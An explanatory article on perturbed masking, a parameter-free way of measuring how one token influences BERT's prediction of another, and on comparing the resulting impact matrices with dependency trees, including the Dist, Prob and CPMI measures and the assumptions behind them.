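# Perturbed masking: measuring how one token influences another in masked language models

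## Masked language models and the question of which word influences which

Perturbed masking is a method for measuring how much one word matters to a language model's prediction of another. In the sentence "It closed on Sunday," someone who sees only "It closed on ___" will guess a day or a date. If *on* is hidden too, the last word could just as well be *early*, *week* or *doors*. The guess depends heavily on the preposition, and hiding *It* instead would change it far less. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, made the same comparison with BERT, a widely studied language model. They hid one word, recorded the list of numbers that BERT computed for the gap, then hid a second word as well and measured how much those numbers changed. Repeating this for every pair of words in a sentence gives a table of influences. They wanted to know whether such a table would reveal grammatical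 structure that BERT had learned from plain text without being taught grammar.

### How BERT learns to fill gaps

A language model assigns probabilities to words, given other words in the text. Many models predict each word only from the words to its left. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, wanted to use the words on both sides. But in a network with several layers that reads in both directions, information about a word reaches that word's own position through its neighbours, which makes predicting the word trivial. They therefore hid some of the words and trained the network to restore them. A model trained this way is called a masked language model.

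BERT works on tokens, which are often whole words but can be pieces of words, called subwords. A common word such as *dog* is a single token, while *flightless* is split into two, *flight* and *##less*, where ## marks a continuation. Subwords let BERT's fixed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens cover rare words.

In each stretch of training text, Devlin and colleagues randomly selected 15% of the tokens for the model to predict. They replaced 80% of these with [MASK], a special token that stands for a gap, replaced 10% with a random token, and left 10% unchanged. If *hairy* was selected in "my dog is hairy", the model would usually receive "my dog is [MASK]" and occasionally "my dog is apple" or the original sentence. In all three cases it had to predict *hairy*. They used this mixture because [MASK] never occurs in ordinary use. A network trained with only [MASK] at the selected positions could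 neglect the vectors it computes for visible words, whereas with the mixture any visible word might be wrong or might be one to predict. When Devlin and colleagues replaced every selected token with [MASK] instead, performance barely changed on a sentence-pair inference task for which they trained the network further, but the score for recognising names fell by 0.9 points when they used the network's vectors without further training.

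About one in eight of BERT's training tokens was a [MASK], and inputs with several gaps were common. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. BERT also learned to decide whether one passage follows another in the original document.

BERT computes a list of numbers, or vector, for each token, called the token's representation. Wu and colleagues used the smaller of the two original versions of BERT, which has twelve layers and produces vectors with 768 entries. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position using information from the other positions, so *closed* has a different representation in "It closed on Sunday" than in "a closed door". At a masked position, the final vector contains information about the missing word that the network has computed from the surrounding text. A last step converts this vector into a probability for each entry in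 the vocabulary. Perturbed masking uses either the vector at the masked position or a probability computed from it.

### Dependency trees

Checking whether a table of influences resembles grammar requires grammar in a form that a program can compare. Most of this research uses dependency trees, in which every word except the root attaches to exactly one other word, its head. In "It closed on Sunday", the root is *closed*. *It* attaches to *closed* as its subject, *Sunday* attaches to *closed* because it gives the time, and *on* attaches to *Sunday*.

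That last link is a matter of convention, and other annotation schemes make *on* the head of *Sunday*. A treebank is a collection of sentences with trees that all follow one such convention. The Penn Treebank, with its text from the *Wall Street Journal*, is the usual choice for English. Universal Dependencies is a community project that applies a single scheme across languages. In *Universal Dependencies v2*, Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues (2020) counted 90 languages. The release by Zeman and colleagues (2026), *Universal Dependencies 2.18*, contains 2.3 million sentences.

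The usual score is the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the share of words that a method attaches to the right head. It should be compared with the score of a simple baseline, such as attaching every word to the one on its right, which requires no knowledge of English. In the example, this rule finds the heads of *It* and *on* and misses only that of *Sunday*. It usually scores lower than two out of three, but it is still harder to beat than it looks because English puts many words directly before their heads.

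### Probes, and what a probe learns

By 2020 researchers had two main ways of looking for links between words inside BERT. One was to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the language model's representations as input and learns from a treebank to predict, for instance, the head of each word. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. If the probe does well on new sentences, researchers conclude that the representations contain the grammar.

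Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether the classifier might have learned the task from the treebank. They built control tasks with the same kind of output as the real task but no linguistic content. For dependency links, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last, and kept that rule for every occurrence of the word. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the classifier can succeed only by memorising which rule goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

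| Probe | Task | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Parts of speech | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | Parts of speech | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear | Dependency heads | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | Dependency heads | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The probe in the bottom row, a popular kind with 1,000 hidden units, found the correct head 92.3% of the time and learned arbitrary attachments slightly better than that. Its success on real grammar is therefore weak evidence about the representations, since the probe could evidently have stored a great deal by itself. This doesn't prove that it did so, or that the grammar was absent from the representations. Hewitt and Liang ran these tests on ELMo, an older model that BERT had overtaken, and found partial remedies. For parts of speech, cutting the hidden layer to ten units left accuracy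 at 97.2 and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes selectivity's assumption that the representation contributes nothing when labels are random. The paper's prompting-based probe was the least selective of those compared, but its other experiments suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang had themselves noticed that memorising is easier from a layer where word identity is easy to recover. Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the answer to the worry about probes.

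*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies of BERT, repeats a warning from earlier work that finding a pattern in the representations does not show how the model uses it. This problem would remain even with a perfectly selective probe, because a vector may carry information about a word's head that the model does not use in any prediction.

### Attention weights as evidence

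The other approach was to read the links directly from the network. BERT moves information between positions through attention heads (no relation to the heads of dependency trees), twelve in each of its twelve layers. For each position $i$ an attention head computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, and from these a weight for every pair of positions:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i^\top k_l)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

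The weights for a given $i$ add up to 1, and the output $o_i$ is the corresponding weighted average of the value vectors. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ looks like a measure of how much word $j$ influences word $i$, and it can be read directly from the model without any additional training.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated the word with the largest weight as each attention head's prediction of a grammatical link. Some heads specialized in particular relations. One linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed-distance rule. Over all relations, though, the best single head reached a UAS of 34.5, compared with 26.3 for the rule that picks the word to the right. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, built a complete tree from each head's weights.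 Although they supplied the correct root from the treebank, an advantage the trivial chain did not have, they found no head that parsed whole sentences much better than the chain.

Perhaps the grammar is spread over many attention heads. Clark and colleagues combined the attention weights of all 144 heads with information about the words themselves and reached a UAS of 77, well above what the same procedure scored on a network with largely random parameters. But they used a classifier trained on a treebank to do this, so the doubts about probes also apply here.

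A large attention weight also may not mean that a token has much influence on the output. Clark and colleagues found that in layers 6 to 10 more than half of all attention goes to the separator, a token that marks the end of a passage and has no meaning of its own. They tested whether this attention matters by using gradients. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one of the numbers used to compute it changes very slightly. From layer 5 onward the gradients for attention to the separator were very small, so slightly changing that attention would hardly affect the output. Clark and colleagues suspect that an attention head puts its weight on the separator when its specialised function does not apply.

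Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, had already made this point about smaller, recurrent networks that classify texts and answer questions. They compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. The rank correlation between attention and gradients, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.37 on film reviews and around 0.1 on a newsgroup task. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed more with each other than with attention. Jain and Wallace also replaced the attention weights, and in one negative review they moved the emphasis from *waste* to *was* without changing the prediction.

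Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace's replacement experiment separated the attention weights from the network that computes them. It also searched for new weights for each text, which allows so much freedom that finding a substitute is unsurprising. They argued that attention might offer an explanation without offering the only one. When they trained whole models to produce deviant weights, those weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's substitutes had. The deviant weights were also less useful to a simpler classifier, which scored 0.700 on film reviews with them and 0.905 with the original weights. This is a fair defence of attention as better than arbitrary, but it does not refute the weak correlations Jain and Wallace reported, and Wiegreffe and Pinter said they found that part of the work convincing.

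Attention weights are harder to interpret in BERT because it stacks twelve layers, where these networks had one layer of attention. After the first layer, the vector at the position of *Sunday* already contains information from *closed* and *on*, so a weight on that position is no longer a weight on that word alone. Rogers and colleagues likewise conclude from the nonlinear steps between layers that the pattern in a single attention head shows only part of what the model computes.

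### Why do without trained parameters

Perturbed masking avoids both difficulties. It adds no parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and uses no treebank to compute its scores, so if the scores resemble grammar, the resemblance cannot have come from a classifier that memorised the grammar. And because the method measures how BERT's output changes when a word is masked, it does not rely on the meaning of any weight inside the model. Rogers and colleagues singled it out for the first of these advantages, remarking that earlier attempts to recover trees from BERT's representations had all added some knowledge to the probe.

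Both ideas had been used before. Htut and colleagues had also trained nothing, and leave-one-out scores also depend on removing a word. Wu and colleagues also cite two studies from 2019 that disturbed the input to interpret a model, one of them using BERT's own gap-filling task. Perturbed masking differs from those studies by disturbing the text in two stages instead of one, which produces a separate score for each pair of words.

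A supervised probe is trained to reproduce linguists' trees. Perturbed masking involves no such training, so Wu and colleagues could not guarantee that its scores would match those trees. Close agreement would be informative because the procedure isn't designed to produce it. Poor agreement would be harder to interpret, because BERT might lack the structure, the scores might fail to capture it, or the model might follow a different convention, such as treating *on* as the head of *Sunday*.

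## How perturbed masking computes an impact matrix

Perturbed masking measures the impact of one word on BERT's prediction of another, giving a number for every ordered pair of words in a sentence. Computing how much *on* matters to the prediction of *Sunday* in "It closed on Sunday" takes three steps.

1. Replace *Sunday* with [MASK], run BERT on "It closed on [MASK]", and record the vector at the fourth position.
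2. Replace *on* as well, run BERT on "It closed [MASK] [MASK]", and record the vector at the fourth position again.
3. Measure the difference between the two vectors.

With $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ for the vectors from steps 1 and 2, the definition by Wu and colleagues is

$$f(x_i, x_j) = d(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}), \qquad \mathbf{u} = H_\theta(\mathbf{x} \setminus \{x_i\})_i, \qquad \mathbf{v} = H_\theta(\mathbf{x} \setminus \{x_i, x_j\})_i$$

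Here $\mathbf{x} = [x_1, \dots, x_T]$ is the sentence as a list of $T$ tokens, $x_i$ is the token to predict (*Sunday*), and $x_j$ is the token whose effect we measure (*on*). $H_\theta(\cdot)_i$ is the vector that BERT, with its trained parameters $\theta$, computes at position $i$. $\mathbf{x} \setminus \{x_i\}$ is the sentence with $x_i$ replaced by [MASK], rather than removed as in the usual set notation, so the other tokens keep their positions. The function $d$ turns two vectors into one number. Since $\theta$ stays fixed and the two inputs differ only at position $j$, any difference between the vectors comes from replacing $x_j$.

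### Why the predicted word must be hidden first

Both inputs have [MASK] at position $i$, in place of *Sunday*, so BERT has to predict the missing word from the context. It would be simpler to leave *Sunday* visible and hide only *on*, but this would barely lower the probability of *Sunday*. BERT's training included predicting some visible tokens, and the best guess at a visible position is usually the word already there. The vector for *Sunday* might still change, because it also contains information about the surrounding words, but the change would not measure how much *on* helps to predict *Sunday*.

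Earlier methods changed the input only once. In *Inducing Syntactic Trees from BERT Representations* (2019), Rosa and Mareček deleted one word from a sentence and examined how BERT's representations of the other words changed. They hypothesized that deleting a dispensable word, such as an adjective, would change the other representations less than deleting the main verb, which makes the sentence ungrammatical. One deletion is enough to estimate how dispensable a word is to the whole sentence. They then used these estimates, for single words and longer phrases, to build dependency trees. According to Wu and colleagues, they did this by adding simple heuristics to a chain baseline. Unlike masking, deletion also moves every later word one position to the left.

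For machine translation, a single change is enough to score pairs of words. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, wanted to know which source word each word of a translation corresponds to. Their model predicts the target word $y_i$ from the source sentence $\mathbf{x}$ and the target words before it, $y_{<i}$. They defined the relevance of source word $x_j$ as a drop in probability:

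$$R(y_i, x_j) = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, \mathbf{x}) - P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, \mathbf{x}_{(j,0)})$$

The second term replaces $x_j$ with a vector of zeros. Neither term has the word $y_i$ in its input, so it doesn't need to be hidden. BERT normally reads the whole sentence at once, so Wu and colleagues' method uses the first masking to create the same situation. Li and colleagues also applied their formula to pairs of words within the translation, but there it can only measure the effect of an earlier word on a later one, whereas a masked language model allows measurement in both directions.

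Their experiments on Chinese–English translation give some reason to prefer such a score to attention weights. With a six-layer model, the drop in probability gave an alignment error rate of 41.77 (lower is better), while attention gave 45.22 at its best layer and 56.44 on average over the layers. A conventional statistical aligner did better than both, at 36.57.

Li and colleagues also tried replacing a word with randomly chosen words instead of the zero vector. They averaged the resulting probabilities to estimate what the model would predict if it did not know the source word. The error rate was 44.92 with one random word and 41.73 with fifty, about the same as with a single run using the zero vector. They suggest that the zero vector works well because dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, had already accustomed the model to missing inputs. Perturbed masking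 also uses one fixed replacement, the [MASK] token.

### Dist, Prob and CPMI

Wu and colleagues tried two versions of $d$. The first, Dist, is the ordinary Euclidean distance between $\mathbf{u}$, the vector with only $x_i$ masked, and $\mathbf{v}$, the vector with both words masked:

$$\text{Dist} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{768} (u_k - v_k)^2}$$

The other version, Prob, uses the probabilities that BERT derives from these vectors. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the true word $x_i$ when only $x_i$ is masked, and $p_2$ its probability when $x_j$ is masked too. Then

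$$\text{Prob} = p_1 - p_2$$

Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, used the same two probabilities but took the difference of their logarithms. They named the result contextualized pointwise mutual information, or CPMI:

$$\text{CPMI} = \log p_1 - \log p_2 = \log \frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

In their example, "That theory is realistic", the CPMI between *realistic* and *theory* compares the probability of *realistic* in "That theory is [MASK]" with its probability in "That [MASK] is [MASK]".

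The name CPMI comes from pointwise mutual information (PMI), an older measure of how strongly two words are associated. PMI is the logarithm of $p(x \mid y)/p(x)$, where the ratio is how many times more likely $x$ becomes once $y$ is known. It doesn't depend on the other words in the sentence, but grammatical links do. Hoover and colleagues give an example in which *crows* is the subject of *retreated* in "I see that the crows retreated" but not in "The mongoose pursued by crows retreated". The PMI of the two words is the same in both sentences, but their CPMI can differ because both of its probabilities are conditional on the rest of the sentence.

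Prob and CPMI can disagree about which of two pairs has the stronger connection, as these invented numbers show (with natural logarithms):

| Pair | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Prob | CPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | ln 1.5 = 0.41 |

Prob gives pair B an impact ten times as large as pair A's, but CPMI gives pair A an impact more than three times as large as pair B's, because masking the second word in pair A cuts the true word's probability to a quarter. Unlike CPMI, Prob can never exceed $p_1$, so a word that is hard for BERT to predict, such as an unusual name, gets low Prob scores with every other word in the sentence.

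This kind of disagreement arises only between pairs with different predicted words. For one predicted word, $p_1$ is the same whichever context word is masked next, and both scores rise as $p_2$ falls. Prob and CPMI therefore rank the context words for *Sunday* in the same order. The choice between them matters when a program compares scores for different predicted words, as it must to build a tree for the whole sentence.

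Dist can rank context words differently even for a single predicted word, because it measures how far the whole vector moves. Hiding a context word might leave the probability of *Sunday* unchanged while making *Monday* less likely and *schedule* more likely, and Dist would reflect that change. Dist doesn't use the true word. With the last word masked, "It closed on Sunday" and "It closed on schedule" become the same input, so all Dist impacts on the last word are identical in the two sentences. Prob and CPMI would generally differ, since they use the probability of *Sunday* in one case and of *schedule* in the other.

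The measures also treat misleading context differently. Prob and CPMI are negative when masking a context word makes the true word more likely. Dist is a distance and cannot be negative, so it counts misleading words as influential, just like helpful ones. Hoover and colleagues considered ignoring the sign of CPMI, which would have the same effect. This generally brought their trees somewhat closer to linguists' trees, but it would also link words that are informative about each other's absence. They saw no clear justification for that, so they kept the sign in their main results.

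Wu and colleagues made Dist their default because its trees agreed better with linguists' trees than those from Prob. Hoover and colleagues were testing whether words that predict each other statistically also tend to have a grammatical link, so they needed a measure of statistical dependence, even if a distance between vectors produced better trees.

### Reading the matrix

Repeating the computation for every pair of tokens gives the impact matrix $\mathcal{F}$, a $T \times T$ table whose entry in row $i$, column $j$ is $f(x_i, x_j)$. Each row corresponds to the token BERT has to predict, and each column to the token whose removal is being tested. The following matrix for the example sentence uses invented Dist values.

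| Predicted word | *It* hidden | *closed* hidden | *on* hidden | *Sunday* hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *It* | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| *closed* | 4 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| *on* | 1 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| *Sunday* | 1 | 5 | 8 | 0 |

The diagonal is zero because masking a word that is already masked changes nothing. The bottom row lists the effects of the other words on the prediction of *Sunday*, and *on* has the largest effect. The column for *closed* lists the effects of *closed* on the other three predictions.

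The matrix is not symmetric. *Sunday* affects the prediction of *on* by 9, while *on* affects the prediction of *Sunday* by 8. Both numbers use the input "It closed [MASK] [MASK]", but the first compares its third vector with the third vector from "It closed [MASK] Sunday", and the second compares its fourth vector with the fourth vector from "It closed on [MASK]".

Prob would be asymmetric even if BERT's probabilities were consistent. Suppose that, given the rest of a sentence, one word has probability 0.01 and another 0.20, and that knowing either word makes the other four times as likely. The probabilities rise to 0.04 and 0.80, so Prob is 0.03 in one direction and 0.60 in the other. CPMI is ln 4 in both directions. Consistent probabilities always give equal CPMI values in the two directions because they satisfy $p(x \mid y)\,p(y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$.

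In practice CPMI is not symmetric either. Hoover and colleagues explain that nothing in the training of these models forces their estimates to be symmetric. They added the scores for the two directions to get one number per pair, and found that using either direction alone, or the larger of the two scores, gave very similar overall results.

Wu and colleagues computed matrices for 1,000 English sentences from a Universal Dependencies treebank and displayed examples as heatmaps, with darker cells for larger impacts. One example is a sentence that begins "For those who follow social media transitions on Capitol Hill" and ends "this will be a little different". Most dark cells form short stripes near the diagonal, so strong effects occur mainly between nearby words. The column for *different* has a vertical stripe in the rows of the words just before it, which means that hiding *different* strongly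 changes BERT's predictions for those words. In the reference tree, *different* is also the grammatical head of the other words in the final clause. *Transitions* and *Hill* show similar patterns.

The heatmap also shows a much greater impact between *media* and *transitions* than between *on* and *transitions*. Both words stand next to *transitions*, so distance is unlikely to explain the difference. Grammar could explain it, since *media* is closer to *transitions* in the phrase structure, where "on Capitol Hill" forms a phrase of its own. But the difference could also arise because *media* gives more information than *on* about what kind of noun is missing.

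A group of words that strongly affect each other appears as a dark square block along the diagonal. Wu and colleagues see four of these blocks in the example, one of them "on Capitol Hill". The two middle blocks also affect each other fairly strongly, which Wu and colleagues interpret as joining them into a larger verb phrase. A program can search for such groups by trying every point at which to cut the sentence in two. Each cut divides the matrix into four rectangles, two on the diagonal with the impacts inside each part and two off the diagonal with the impacts between the parts. A good cut has high averages in the diagonal rectangles and low averages in the others.

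In the blog post *Unsupervised Word Segmentation and Syntax Parsing*, 苏剑林 (Su Jianlin, 2020) applied a simpler rule to Chinese, which is written without spaces between words. Su averaged the impacts in both directions between each pair of neighbouring tokens and placed a word boundary wherever the average fell below a threshold. The printed examples look mostly sensible, with some errors, but Su reported no accuracy score.

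The matrix does not mark which word is the root of the sentence. To find the root without a treebank, Wu and colleagues chose the word with the largest row total, which in the invented matrix is *closed*, with 17. They describe this rule only as a simple heuristic. A row total measures how much the other words affect the prediction of a word, but *different* stood out as a head because of its column, which shows how much it affects the other words. Choosing the largest column total in the invented matrix would select *Sunday*, with 18.

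### Words that BERT splits

Treebanks link whole words to one another, but BERT may split a word into several tokens. In "Penguins are flightless birds", masking only *flight* would leave *##less* visible and make the word much easier to guess. Wu and colleagues therefore mask all of a word's tokens together.

To measure the impact of *birds* on *flightless*, they mask both pieces of *flightless*, then *birds* as well, and compute a distance at each piece of *flightless*. The impact is the average of the two distances. They tried alternatives to averaging and saw no significant difference. To measure the impact of *flightless* on another word, they assume that its pieces have equal effects and use the value for the first. If the program masks all the pieces in the same step, this assumption is exactly true, because the masked input is the same whichever piece the program started from.

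CPMI requires the probability of the whole word, and BERT supplies probabilities only for single tokens. Hoover and colleagues multiply the probability of the first piece by the probability of the second given the first, and so on from left to right:

$$p(\textit{flightless}) = p(\textit{flight}) \times p(\textit{\#\#less} \mid \textit{flight})$$

This gives a proper score for words of any length, but it imposes an order that BERT doesn't otherwise need, since it reads in both directions. Grouping tokens into units in the same way also extends the method to phrases and clauses.

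### What the computation costs

A sentence of $T$ tokens requires $T$ inputs with one mask. It has $T(T-1)$ ordered pairs, but the input with both $x_i$ and $x_j$ masked is the same in either order. One run of BERT on it supplies the vector at position $i$ for $f(x_i, x_j)$ and the vector at position $j$ for $f(x_j, x_i)$. The number of different inputs is therefore

$$T + \frac{T(T-1)}{2} = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

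For 20 tokens this is 20 + 190 = 210 inputs. A program that ran each ordered pair separately would need 20 + 380 = 400. Either way, the number of inputs grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Even when both orders of a pair share an input, 100 tokens require 5,050 inputs and 500 tokens require 125,250. Each run also takes longer on a longer text, so the total computing time grows at least with the cube of the length. The runs don't depend on each other, so a computer can process many at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

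When words consist of several tokens, the number of runs depends on the number of words, because each word's tokens are masked together. The English sentences in the treebank that Wu and colleagues used for their heatmaps average 17.7 words, according to Hoover and colleagues. At that average length, 1,000 sentences require at least 166,000 runs. Reading attention weights takes one run per sentence, and deleting each word once, as Rosa and Mareček did, takes about as many runs as there are words. The extra work is manageable on ordinary hardware for single sentences, but for long documents it is a reason to consider using gradients instead, since they need less computation.

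## What must hold for the score to mean influence

Perturbed masking produces an impact matrix for any sentence, even from a network whose parameters are random. To read the entries as the influence of one word on another, we have to assume that the model treats [MASK] as missing information and that it makes sense to judge words one pair at a time. Dist also requires that the distance between two vectors reflects a change in the prediction, and CPMI requires that the model's probabilities are consistent with each other.

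### [MASK] as missing information

To measure what *on* contributes to the prediction of *Sunday*, we need BERT's output when the word before the gap is unknown. [MASK] is a suitable replacement for *on* because BERT often had to predict a word from a passage with several gaps during training. Deleting *on* would instead give "It closed Sunday", a normal sentence with different grammar. Training never used a vector of zeros in place of a word, so replacing *on* with one might change the output only because the input is unfamiliar.

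A mask still carries some information. Each [MASK] in BERT stands for exactly one token, so "It closed [MASK] [MASK]" shows that one token separates *closed* from the last word. The impact of *on* therefore measures the effect of that particular word, not the effect of having a word there at all. The number of masks also shows how many tokens a hidden word has. Hiding *flightless* leaves two masks, which rules out every word that BERT stores as a single token.

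Masks would be a worse problem if they disturbed the model's processing of the other words. Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Masks Can Be Distracting*, found such an effect in masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hidden rule, such as picking the adjective from three words. Each prompt contained 10 examples that followed the rule and 40 distracting examples of another task, in random order, and ended with a question whose answer was a single masked token. They appended extra masks after the answer and scored only the answer.

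The extra masks contained nothing relevant, but they reduced the accuracy of LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, by up to 23 percentage points. The version of LLaDA tuned to follow instructions lost up to 27 points. Appending a string of dots instead reduced the two versions' accuracy by at most 3 and 10 points, respectively, so repetition alone does not explain the drop.

Piskorz and colleagues also appended 50 masks and computed the gradient of the answer's score for each input token. For the base version of LLaDA, the normalised gradient averaged 0.234 for the masks and 0.005 for the other tokens. The 50 ordinary tokens closest to the answer also averaged 0.005, so the masks' position near the answer can't fully explain their higher average. Dream, a second diffusion model, had an even higher average for masks in its base version, 0.282, yet it lost only about 6 points of accuracy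 when some 20 masks were added to its prompts. So a high gradient for masks doesn't always mean that they reduce accuracy much.

These results apply only partly to BERT. Both diffusion models are far larger than BERT, and their prompts ended in a long block of masks, which random masking rarely produces in training. Perturbed masking adds only one mask to an input that already has one. Piskorz and colleagues also largely fixed the problem in LLaDA with about 1,200 steps of further training that encouraged the same predictions regardless of the number of extra masks. The problem therefore depends on how a model was trained, and BERT was trained differently. The study gives good reason to doubt that masks are neutral, but it doesn't measure the effect of a second mask in BERT.

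That second mask matters most in short sentences. Two masks hide 40% of a five-token sentence, while BERT's training replaced about 12% of tokens with [MASK]. Masking whole clauses can hide an even larger share.

If every extra mask added the same amount to the impact, wherever it stood, the ranking of the context words would not change. But a mask beside the predicted word may well disturb the prediction more than a distant one. Neighbouring words would then score too high in the matrix, and because English words often attach to a neighbour, the resulting trees would look more grammatical than they should.

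One could check the score by averaging over many random replacements for the context word, which made little difference when Li and colleagues tried it for translation. Averaging would not address the objection that any replacement also changes the attention between the remaining words.

### Cues that overlap or work together

Perturbed masking hides one context word at a time. This can make an important word look irrelevant if another word supplies the same information. In "These dogs are asleep", both *These* and *dogs* show that the verb must be plural. Suppose BERT gives *are* a probability of 0.95 with both cues visible, 0.94 with either one alone and 0.50 with neither. Hiding either word alone lowers the probability by only 0.01, but hiding both lowers it by 0.45.

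The two Prob scores therefore add up to 0.02, although masking both cues lowers the probability by 0.45. Taking logarithms doesn't help, since the CPMI for each cue is ln(0.95/0.94), or about 0.01, while the same calculation with both cues masked gives 0.64. Dist could show a larger change in the vector, but it also compares inputs in which at least one cue is always visible. So a low impact is weak evidence that a word doesn't matter. Gradients can fail in a similar way when the output has levelled off (saturation).

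Some words matter only in combination. In "The capital of France is Paris", *Paris* is hard to predict if either *capital* or *France* is hidden, because there are many capitals and many things one could say about France. Suppose that *Paris* has a probability of 0.90 when both words are visible and 0.05 if either or both are hidden. Hiding either word then lowers the probability by 0.85, and so does hiding both. Each word's score equals the full joint effect, and the two scores don't show that neither word would have helped without the other.

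If one word affects another only through a third, their score should be close to zero because the third word stays visible. This suits dependency trees, which contain only direct links. But words that provide overlapping cues get low scores for the same reason, even when one of them is the verb's subject.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit differently. They start with all the cues hidden, reveal them one by one, and average each cue's contribution over every possible order. If $v$ is the probability of the correct word given the visible cues, the value of the first of two cues is

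$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

Perturbed masking with Prob uses only the second bracket, which is 0.01 for *are* and 0.85 for *Paris*. The first bracket is 0.44 for *are* and 0 for *Paris*.

| Predicted word | Prob for each cue | Shapley value for each cue | Effect of hiding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *are* | 0.01 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
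| *Paris* | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.85 |

The Shapley values add up to the joint effect in both cases. *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) used them with two multilingual masked models to locate information about a word's number, gender, case or tense. In 172 of 247 tasks across 42 languages, the words before the target held more of this information than the words after it. However, the method scores positions around a word and needs a trained classifier, so it lacks the main advantage of perturbed masking.

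Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. For one predicted word in a 20-word sentence, there are $2^{19}$, or 524,288, ways to choose which other words to hide. Sampling some of the orders reduces the computation, but the inputs still hide half the context on average, so the results depend even more on [MASK] being a neutral stand-in. If a researcher already suspects that certain words form a group, masking them together takes much less computation.

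### Distance and the prediction

How much the prediction changes depends on the direction in which the vector moves, and Dist measures only the distance. In a simplified version of BERT's last step, each word in the vocabulary has a fixed vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the representation $(h_1, h_2)$. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives the probabilities. Let the vocabulary contain only *Sunday*, with the vector (1, 3), and *Monday*, with (0, 3). The scores are then

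$$s_{\text{Sunday}} = h_1 + 3h_2, \qquad s_{\text{Monday}} = 3h_2$$

Raising $h_2$ by 10 adds 30 to both scores. Dist is 10, but the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the difference between the scores. Raising $h_1$ by 1 gives a Dist of only 1 but multiplies the odds of *Sunday* against *Monday* by about 2.7.

Real models also have directions that matter far more to distances than to predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five of a representation's 768 entries, which they called rogue dimensions, often dominate comparisons between words. They removed one entry in BERT's last layer and recomputed the cosine similarities, which measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The new similarities accounted for only 21% of the variation in the old ones. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance.

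Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the model depends on the same entries by setting one entry at a time to zero and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed. The entries that dominated similarity did not dominate the predictions, but they noted that this mismatch was less drastic in BERT's last layer than in the last layers of the other models.

Euclidean distance squares the differences between entries, so it is especially sensitive to large ones. If one entry changes by 10 and the other 767 change by 0.2 each, the single entry makes up 77% of the sum of squares but only 6% of the sum of absolute changes. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites an older argument for preferring absolute differences in high dimensions for this reason.

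Dist is probably less distorted than comparisons between different words. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) corrects its cosine similarities because even randomly chosen words can have very similar representations. A vector entry with a large, nearly constant value can cause this, but it cancels out when Dist subtracts one vector from the other. Only entries that vary widely remain a problem. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions correlate strongly with punctuation and a token's position in the text, but Dist always compares two vectors from the same position.

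*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) supports this with an experiment. Its method, Value Zeroing, also measures how much a token's representation changes when another token's contribution is removed, although it intervenes inside the network. Cosine, Euclidean and rank-based distances all gave the same pattern of scores, and normalising the vectors made no noticeable difference. The paper suggests that this is because the method compares each token with itself. This result is the best available answer to the worry about rogue dimensions, but it does not address the two-word example, because several distances can agree and still all measure a change that has no effect on the prediction.

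A simple precaution would be to divide each difference by $\sigma_k$, the usual spread of entry $k$ across many tokens:

$$\text{Dist}_{\text{std}} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{768} \left(\frac{u_k - v_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2}$$

For a distance, this is equivalent to the standardisation that Timkey and van Schijndel recommend. The geometry would not matter at all if one compared the predictions themselves, for example by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over the whole vocabulary. Like Dist, total variation can be computed without knowing the true word, and it requires no further runs of BERT.

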